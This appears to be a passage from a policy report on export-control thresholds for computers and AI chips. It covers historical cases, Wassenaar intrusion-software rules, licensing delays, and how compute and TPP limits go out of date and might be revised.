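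Apple's television commercial for the G4 surrounded it with tanks and exaggerated the rule by claiming that the government had classified the computer as a weapon. The rule covered more than it should have, but the harm was small and brief. A Chinese design studio could have bought a G4 after ten days if no department objected, and buyers in Europe and Japan needed no licence. President Clinton had already announced in July 1999 that the notification level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, and the change took effect in January 2000, about five months after the launch.

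Sony's PlayStation 2 went on sale in Japan in March 2000 for 39,800 yen. Sony rated its processor at 6.2 billion 32-bit operations per second, or about 4,100 MTOPS by the same rough method. In April, the BBC reported that Japan's trade ministry had placed the console under export controls because its graphics processing might help guide missiles. Anyone taking more than 50,000 yen worth out of the country needed a permit, so the requirement applied to two consoles but not one. Sony still launched it in the United States that October and eventually sold more than 150 million worldwide.

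The ministry was right about what the hardware could do. In 2003 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois linked about 70 PlayStation 2s into a scientific computer. In 2010 the US Air Force built a cluster from around 1,700 PlayStation 3s and used it to process radar images. Players and military researchers wanted the same console, so a limit on its speed could not have separated them. The number of consoles each bought would have distinguished them, because a player doesn't need hundreds.

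### Intrusion software

An entry without a numerical threshold can also cover too much. In December 2013 the members of Wassenaar agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". They had in mind companies such as Hacking Team in Milan, which sold governments the means to break into phones and computers. The definition covered software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also extracts data, alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. Members listed the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with this software, and the technology for developing it. They left the software itself off the list because victims would otherwise have been carrying a controlled item on their phones.

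Security researchers objected that this described their own work. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser usually proves it by writing a small program that makes the browser run instructions supplied from outside. Companies hire testers to break into their networks with the same kinds of tools criminals use. Explaining a flaw to a colleague abroad could count as exporting technology for the development of intrusion software.

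The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) adopted the other changes from the 2013 plenary and planned a separate cybersecurity rule for that September. The proposal came out in May 2015 and drew more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences to keep reporting and fixing flaws. Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year as sponsor of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty about the entry, which Japan had already adopted. Google's warning was a prediction, Hewlett-Packard's withdrawal was a precaution, and both companies had an interest in the result. But the withdrawal did hurt defenders, because the contest was meant to pass flaws on to manufacturers.

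BIS dropped the proposal and asked Wassenaar to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 members replaced "operation" with the narrower "command and control", and exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The United States adopted the revised text in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement, and added its own licence exception.

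The exemptions protect most defensive work, but they depend on why someone shares the information. Nobody found a property of the code that would distinguish exempt sharing from sharing that may need a licence. For example, a researcher can send a description of a flaw to the software's maker for repair under an exemption, but may need a licence to sell the same description to a spyware company.

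### How much ordinary demand is above the thresholds

The limit of 4,800 affects few gamers. In 2024 the RTX 4090, which exceeds it, was in about 1 per cent of the computers in a monthly survey by Valve, which runs the Steam game store. Below 4,800, the marketing criterion exempts gaming cards from control.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $109 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, judging by the share that came from licensed sales to China. Some of that came from networking equipment, but almost all of the company's current data-centre processors have a TPP far above 4,800. Nearly everyone who buys AI hardware from Nvidia therefore buys something that fits the description in 3A090, and BIS has no objection to most of these buyers. The destination of the hardware protects ordinary commerce much more than the threshold does. Most shipments need no licence because they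 stay in the United States or go to a country for which BIS does not require one.

There is no such protection inside China. The internet companies and the car maker that sought licensed chips have clear civilian uses for them, but the Pentagon has designated some of these buyers as Chinese military companies. BIS told commenters in 2023 that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which directs civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces, made it much harder to identify purely civil sales. If BIS is right, even a perfect description of the chip would not settle whether a sale is purely civil, because the same buyer may have both civilian and military uses for it.

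### Delays, compliance and lost sales

A list that covers harmless sales places little burden on exporters if licences are quick and certain. In the 2023 fiscal year, the US government took an average of 38 days per application and refused 2 per cent of 37,943 applications, according to government figures reported in Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). The low refusal rate suggests that the lists cover many harmless sales, although exporters also tend not to apply when they expect a refusal.

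By August 2025 thousands of applications were stuck, and an unnamed official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. The Commerce Department replied that it would no longer "rubber-stamp" applications that raised grave security questions. A year later, in WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), the head of the US-China Business Council described cases that had waited more than a year, although BIS policy sets a 90-day limit. Current and former employees blamed Jeffrey Kessler's practice of screening every application himself. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026, blamed staff turnover and a policy that kept switching between security and trade.

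The council's survey of 31 companies is the main source for the size of the losses. It reports delays at 95 per cent of them, but no whole number of companies out of 31 gives that figure, so fewer must have answered the question. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) reports that 82 per cent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the delayed order. The council puts the lost business in the billions of dollars. The survey cannot show what 3A090 costs, because the council lobbies for these companies, the sample is small, and the council's members sell pharmaceuticals and machinery as well as chips.

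Nvidia's figures are more reliable because the company reported them to investors under securities law. In May 2025 it said that, besides its $4.5 billion write-off on the H20, it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of the chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. The $8 billion is less certain than the write-off, which the company had already recorded, because it depends on a forecast of what Chinese customers would have bought.

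*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), an independent study by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, including Federal Reserve economists, examines American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to the market, a combined loss of $130 billion, and the study found no sign that they soon replaced the lost customers. The share-price estimate reflects investors' expectations. Because the controls applied to named customers, the study is evidence about the cost of losing a buyer, not about the effects of badly drawn thresholds.

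Compliance costs are the hardest to estimate. One commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that it affected tens of millions of components and other items, each of which needed marking, analysis or other handling, but no independent audit supports that number. The burden does appear to be growing. Holland & Knight expect the November 2026 rule to add a significant new burden for cloud providers and chip designers as well as exporters. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, observes that BIS is also emphasizing enforcement more and engaging less with industry. This shift matters most for criteria like "designed or marketed", because sellers cannot calculate whether a product meets them and have to ask BIS.

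### Four remedies

Governments have tried four ways of sparing ordinary buyers.

| Remedy | Example | What it gives up in objectivity | What it gives up in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Repeated increases in the limit on computers | Nothing | Every product between the old limit and the new one, for every buyer |
| Quantity exemption | 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, in the AI Diffusion Rule | A little: someone has to add up all sellers' shipments | Buyers who split orders or save up chips |
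| Exception by use | Notified Advanced Computing; the recommender exemption; vulnerability disclosure | A lot: it depends on purpose | Buyers who change or misstate their purpose |
| Trusted buyers | American-owned recipients in Malaysia and four other countries | A lot: it depends on who the buyer is | Whatever a trusted buyer resells, rents out or loses |

Raising the threshold is the simplest option. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised the TPP limit for chips outside data centres to 5,500, the RTX 4090 could be exported to China without a licence, while the RTX 5090 would still need a licence or an exception. The L4 and the A100 would stay on the list because of their performance density. The drawback is that three RTX 4090s have the same TPP as an H100. They would be a poor substitute for training large models, since each has only 24 gigabytes of memory and no fast link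 to other chips, but they would be useful for running small ones. For the H200, BIS (2026) instead relaxed its licensing policy, so the chip stays on the list and sellers still have to wait for a decision.

Quantity exemptions suit universities and hospitals best. Mondaq explains that the AI Diffusion Rule exempted amounts of computing power too small to present a significant security risk. A Malaysian university could have bought a server with eight H100s without a licence, and the annual limit of 26.9 million TPP would have covered more than 200 such servers. But chips accumulate, unlike chemicals that a factory uses up, so one recipient could have collected about 5,100 H100s in three years, and ten front companies could have collected ten times as many. A much lower limit, counted against the recipient's total stock, would still have let the university buy its server without a licence,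 with far less risk. BIS instead removed the exemption in November 2026, and the university now needs a licence for its first server.

An exception based on use can be broad without releasing a product to everyone, but someone has to verify that use for years after the sale. BIS has had more success with exceptions for types of product. It told commenters in 2023 that it does not classify DNA-sequencing or network-security appliances as computers, whatever chips they contain, so 4A090 does not cover them. An inspector can recognise a DNA sequencer, and few people would buy one for the processor inside.

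Schemes for trusted buyers suit large companies. The exemption in the five countries comes with monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and an American cloud company has lawyers to handle them. A local competitor has to apply for a licence for the same chips, whatever its record, so the scheme also shifts business towards American companies.

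### Chips, clusters and weights

Dangerous and ordinary users of data-centre chips need the same hardware. An H100 that ranks videos can train a weapons model the next day, and no choice of TPP or density threshold changes that. With gaming cards, the two groups' needs are almost separate, since the RTX 5090D gives players almost everything the RTX 5090 does with 29 per cent less AI speed. But Nvidia could get under the control threshold so easily that the card it sold to Chinese gamers still gave Chinese AI developers 30 per cent of an H100's TPP.

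A limit on clusters has a better chance of leaving ordinary business alone. At $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s, enough to exceed the November 2026 limit, cost about $13 million a year to rent. That is far more than most companies spend on computing, though large online platforms are the main exception. Cluster size distinguishes a hospital or a games studio from the developer of a large model, and an inspector can measure it in one building. The weakness is again that the limit is easy to evade, because a customer can split its order among several providers and lose little except fast connections between them.

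A control list cannot separate the ordinary and harmful uses of a general model, because the same weights serve both. A model that helps a vaccine researcher with a laboratory method can help an attacker with the same method, just as one description of a software flaw helps both defenders and attackers. Some specialised models may be dangerous and have few ordinary users, but training compute does not identify them. Exempting small quantities is meaningless for a file that anyone can copy, and exempting particular uses is unenforceable once the user has the file. Only a trusted-buyer scheme could let ordinary customers hold controlled weights, and it would fail if one customer leaked them.

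## How quickly thresholds go out of date

A threshold that doesn't affect ordinary buyers this year may affect them in five years, because products and methods change while the number stays the same. An entry on a control list can go out of date in three ways.

Ordinary products may come to exceed a control threshold. In 1991 the US government still applied special controls to computers that could perform 100 million floating-point operations per second, although experts expected desktop machines to pass that speed within the year. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) pointed out that officials would then have to police tens of thousands of sites instead of a few hundred.

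Engineers may also design chips that do more of the work that worries governments without scoring higher on the listed parameter. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that switching from 32-bit arithmetic to specialised 16-bit circuits made chips about ten times faster. A limit on 32-bit speed would not have captured that gain, which equals more than seven years of normal progress. TPP accounts for changes of number format but not for memory or the links between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that includes both. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

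Better algorithms may make something dangerous possible with less computing power than the limit allows. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen under their own draft treaty. Models trained at its limit when the agreement takes effect may be much more capable than models trained with the same computing power in 2025.

As products get faster, an old export threshold mostly causes trouble by covering too many sales, so exporters ask for a higher one. An old ceiling in a safety treaty may allow a model it was meant to prevent, because better algorithms need less computing power, so drafters have to lower it. If a new design avoids the control because the parameter does not capture it, changing the number does not help, and drafters need a different measure.

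### When a limit is still worth having

The US government faced this problem with computers in the 1990s and paid for a study. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) proposed a test with three conditions. Important security problems must require very fast computers to solve well. Some country of concern must have the scientific and military skill to use such computers. The computers must also have features that make them possible to control, such as large size, small production runs and few suppliers.

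If the conditions hold, a sensible threshold lies between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of the best computers that a country of concern can get anyway, either because it builds them or because too many suppliers sell them to control. The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding important use that requires more than that. Goodman and colleagues asked the people who did such work for the slowest machine they could manage with. A code-breaker who needs an answer within 24 hours, for example, cannot use a computer that takes a week.

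In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Above it they found a group of research and design uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations, including defence against anti-ship missiles, starting at about 10,000. A threshold could therefore be set between the lower bound and these uses, but only briefly, because they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

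Goodman and colleagues also noticed that the upper bound can fall. As algorithms and software improve, the computing power a given problem needs only goes down. Engineers could already do the design work for the F-22 fighter without a supercomputer.

*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the changes to computer controls that President Clinton announced in October 1995. Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer repeated the study in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They judged the controls still viable but much weaker, because they could find few uses that clearly met all three conditions.

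Single AI chips do badly on this test, because no important use needs one chip with a TPP above 4,800. A developer can spread the work over several slower chips, although this takes more money, effort and time. Goodman and colleagues accepted putting a rival at that disadvantage as a legitimate aim, but it is a weaker reason for a limit than denying a capability outright.

The lower bound for a cluster threshold is the largest cluster China can build from its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 105,000. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many H100s would perform 10^26 operations in four weeks. Huawei's chips may be less efficient in practice, and they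 may never all be used for one job. But a limit meant to keep Chinese developers from training at 10^26 operations would probably fall below that bound today. A limit could still matter for much larger training runs, and for serving a model to hundreds of millions of users.

### A formula for an entry's remaining life

If products improve at a steady rate, one can estimate how long a threshold will last:

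Remaining life = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the present level and the threshold. A threshold at eight times the present level is three doublings away, so if speed doubles every two years, it will reach the threshold in six. The result depends on the growth rate, which varies a good deal within AI. The estimates in the table are from Epoch AI, except for the second row, which is from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

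| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI chips at 16 bits | 1.36× | 2.3 years |
| Speed per chip in leading AI supercomputers | 1.6× | 1.5 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | 5.2 months (4.6 to 6) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.8× to 5.3× | 5 to 14 months |

Gaming cards have improved much more slowly than AI chips in general. The RTX 4070 Ti came out in January 2023 with a TPP of about 2,564, a little under one doubling below the limit of 4,800. With a doubling time of 2.3 years, cards of its class would have reached the limit in early 2025, but its successor, the RTX 5070 Ti, has a TPP of about 2,812 by Nvidia's advertised speed. Between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, TPP rose at a rate that would double it in nearly seven years. At that rate, cards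 of the 4070 Ti's class would reach the limit about six years after January 2023 instead of two.

Renting enough H100s to reach the remote-access limit of 12 million TPP costs about $13 million a year. Suppose that a medium-sized company spends $1 million a year on AI computing. Performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and if rents fall at the same rate, the company's budget will cover 12 million TPP in about six years (1.7 × log₂(13)). By then the limit would no longer separate large developers from everyone else.

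**The cluster limit in MIRI's treaty draft.** The limit is equivalent to sixteen H100s, which have a combined TPP of 253,440. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, has a TPP of about 54,000. At the two growth rates for chips in the table, a single chip would exceed the limit after about three to five years, and a laboratory that bought one would own a covered cluster. Faster chips can therefore make the limits in safety treaties outdated too. The draft's restrictions on designing faster chips would delay this, if they worked.

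**Training compute.** OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, by outside estimates. A threshold of 10^26 was then 2.3 doublings away, so the formula predicts that a model would cross it in 12 months, or in 11 to 14 months using the ends of Epoch AI's range. Grok 3, the first model generally thought to have crossed it, came out in February 2025, almost a year after the 12-month prediction. The 11-to-14-month range reflects uncertainty in the long-run trend, but individual record-breaking runs can come well before or after the trend predicts.

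With growth this fast, even a high threshold soon goes out of date. Epoch AI names Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. A threshold of 10^27 is only one doubling higher, which would take about five months. To last ten years, a threshold would have to be about ten million times as high as the largest present run, and it would cover nothing for most of those years.

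**Algorithmic efficiency.** For a safety ceiling, the two quantities in the logarithm are the training compute that would be dangerous with present methods and the ceiling itself. If danger begins at 10^26 operations and the ceiling is 10^24, methods would have to become a hundred times more efficient before a permitted run was dangerous, which takes 6.6 doublings. Epoch AI found in 2024 that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the ceiling would last between 2.8 and 7.8 years. If danger begins at 10^25 instead, it would last between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

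This is the least reliable of the calculations. Nobody knows at what point models become dangerous, and researchers do not agree on what to count as algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company whose chips run at the same percentage of their peak speed year after year. The company seems to have made no progress, but its engineers may have worked hard to keep that percentage steady while training on many more, and faster, chips. An essay by Anson Ho, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, calls algorithmic progress the least understood driver of AI. The efficiency estimate also covers years when research was unrestricted, whereas the MIRI draft would restrict it.

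Better algorithms weaken chip limits as well. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within about a year. A gaming card with a TPP just below 4,800 can therefore run better models each year, although its TPP does not change.

### How long the American and European lines have lasted

A threshold can fail much sooner than the growth rates suggest if a manufacturer designs a product to fit under it. The release dates in Epoch AI's table of chips show how long this took after the two main US chip rules, and how long BIS then took to respond.

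| Rule announced | First chips made to fit under it | Days later | Next restriction on them | Months after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | A800, 3 November 2022 | 27 | Rule of 17 October 2023 | 11 |
| 17 October 2023 | H20 and L2, 9 November 2023 | 23 | Letter of 9 April 2025, for the H20 | 17 |

The H20 and L2 became known eight days before the second rule took effect. The L2 is a small data-centre chip with a TPP of about 1,540, just under the lowest limit of 1,600. Nvidia could move this fast because it adapted existing chips instead of designing new ones. The dates are for announcements or first reports, and customers received the chips later. Even so, Nvidia needed only about a month to respond to a new rule, while the government took about a year or more to respond to Nvidia's new chips.

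BIS avoided such a race in January 2026 by setting the limits for case-by-case review to fit chips that Nvidia and AMD already sold, but this meant the limits were not based on an estimate of what would be dangerous.

Thresholds on training compute have aged differently, because developers have mostly exceeded them. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act, which uses that figure as a threshold, took effect in August 2024. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold, and developers have released more since.

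The count is an estimate, since many companies do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the lowest-scoring models known to exceed the threshold, and searched Chinese leaderboards separately. It then estimated the compute of each candidate. The count could therefore wrongly include an efficient model trained with less compute than the threshold.

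The 10^26 threshold had been on the American control list for only five weeks when Grok 3 apparently crossed it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 45 to 148 models will exceed this threshold by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 will exceed the European one (both 90 per cent intervals). They also expect more models to cross the thresholds each year than the year before.

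A regulator that receives notifications and safety reports can manage such numbers. They would have been much harder for BIS to manage under 4E091, because each transfer of weights could have needed its own licence. Epoch AI concludes that rules based on training compute must either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

### Reviews and expiry dates

The simplest remedy is to review the threshold on a fixed schedule. Goodman and colleagues recommended doing this at least every twelve months, using a published method that others could repeat. They observed that the government tended to put off reviews until industry complained loudly enough.

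President Clinton decided in 1993 to have computer export controls assessed periodically, but the second study did not appear until 1998, when the Commerce Department described it as "long-awaited". The limits changed more often. In January 2001, the administration relaxed the controls for the sixth time since 1993, according to Wagner's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, complained that officials had not adequately explained the two previous increases in the limits and had ignored clustering.

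Officials can delay a review by not starting it, and industry can skew one by supplying most of the evidence. The National Academies' subpanel described this problem in official assessments of whether foreigners could already buy a product elsewhere. The rules did not define terms such as "sufficient quantity", so each agency interpreted them to suit its own case.

The subpanel preferred an expiry date, or sunset, after which an item would leave the list unless an agency successfully appealed to keep it. It suggested ten years for a computer that cost $1 million or more and two years for one that cost $4,000 or less. Agencies could defeat the system by appealing every time, so the subpanel wanted safeguards against that. Sellers could try to get an earlier date by splitting an expensive system into cheap parts. The subpanel made an exception for machines that make computer components, because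 factories use them for much longer than people use computers.

A sunset clause suits an export list, where the usual error is to keep a limit too long. It would be dangerous in a safety treaty, because a stalled negotiation would remove the limit. The safer default in a treaty is to keep the limit, or to lower it by a fixed percentage each year unless members agree otherwise. Nobody knows the right percentage, because estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely.

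### Thresholds that move by themselves

The National Academies' subpanel also supported a threshold defined by rank, such as the most powerful n per cent of computers on accepted benchmarks. Officials would not need to choose a new number each year. But the result depends on which machines they count. If they include office computers, the top 1 per cent contains many ordinary products, and a manufacturer could push its faster machines out of the top group by selling more slow ones.

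For AI models, Kumar and Manning examined a threshold set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator's workload would stay about the same. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A single company could move a line set at a tenth of the largest training run. If it trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the line would rise to 5 × 10^26 and most existing models would fall below it that day, even if the new model performed poorly. A company could also keep a large run secret, which would keep the line lower for its competitors. Even if no company manipulates the line, a frontier model would drop off the list after about 17 months at the usual growth rate, although its abilities would not have changed. A relative line is therefore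 useful for choosing which new models to examine, but not for deciding which models are safe.

4E091 instead tied its threshold to the compute needed to match the best model with published weights. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If the gap is similar for other abilities, the entry would have covered a typical frontier model for little more than half a year. The best open model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, so a Chinese model would have set the American threshold.

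An index of this kind can rise very quickly if a rival government pays a company to publish a strong model, or if a developer trains an open model on the benchmark questions so that it seems stronger than it is. The agency that keeps the list could also delay a rise by refusing to accept that a benchmark was "widely used".

### Technical bodies and a backstop

An expert body with power to change the threshold can also judge evidence that formulas leave out. The chemical treaty, Wassenaar and the MIRI draft all use technical experts, but governments make the final decision, and that can be slow. A change to the chemical schedules can take 360 days, and training compute grows almost fivefold in that time at the present rate. A new Wassenaar entry can take three years, during which training compute would grow 125-fold and chip speed about 2.5-fold.

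Full delegation would be faster, but it would give companies and governments more reason to try to control the body. Its members would depend on companies for data on chips and training methods, and the people who understand the subject best often work for those companies or hope to. A government that disliked a decision could withhold money or leave a seat empty. The MIRI draft's 30-day changes would work for an emergency but not for lowering the ceiling steadily as algorithms improve, since the United States and China would have to approve each reduction. Someone also has to bring a problem to the body before it can act. The Novichok gap lasted two decades under a procedure that takes a year.

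An end-use control can cover items that a threshold misses, as the supercomputer rule did with the H20. The National Academies' subpanel described several ways to enforce such a control. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and suppliers can build in a way to switch the machine off. Software can also detect the wrong kind of work, such as heavy scientific calculation on a computer that a hospital bought for its accounts.

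The subpanel thought these methods worked best against buyers who moved a computer somewhere else, and advised against relying on them where misuse would be hard to detect. Training an AI model in a data centre that already runs AI models is hard to detect, for example. Buyers can lie about their plans, and sellers have a reason not to ask. Many end-use controls contain thresholds of their own, such as 12 million TPP or 100 petaflops, which also need updating.
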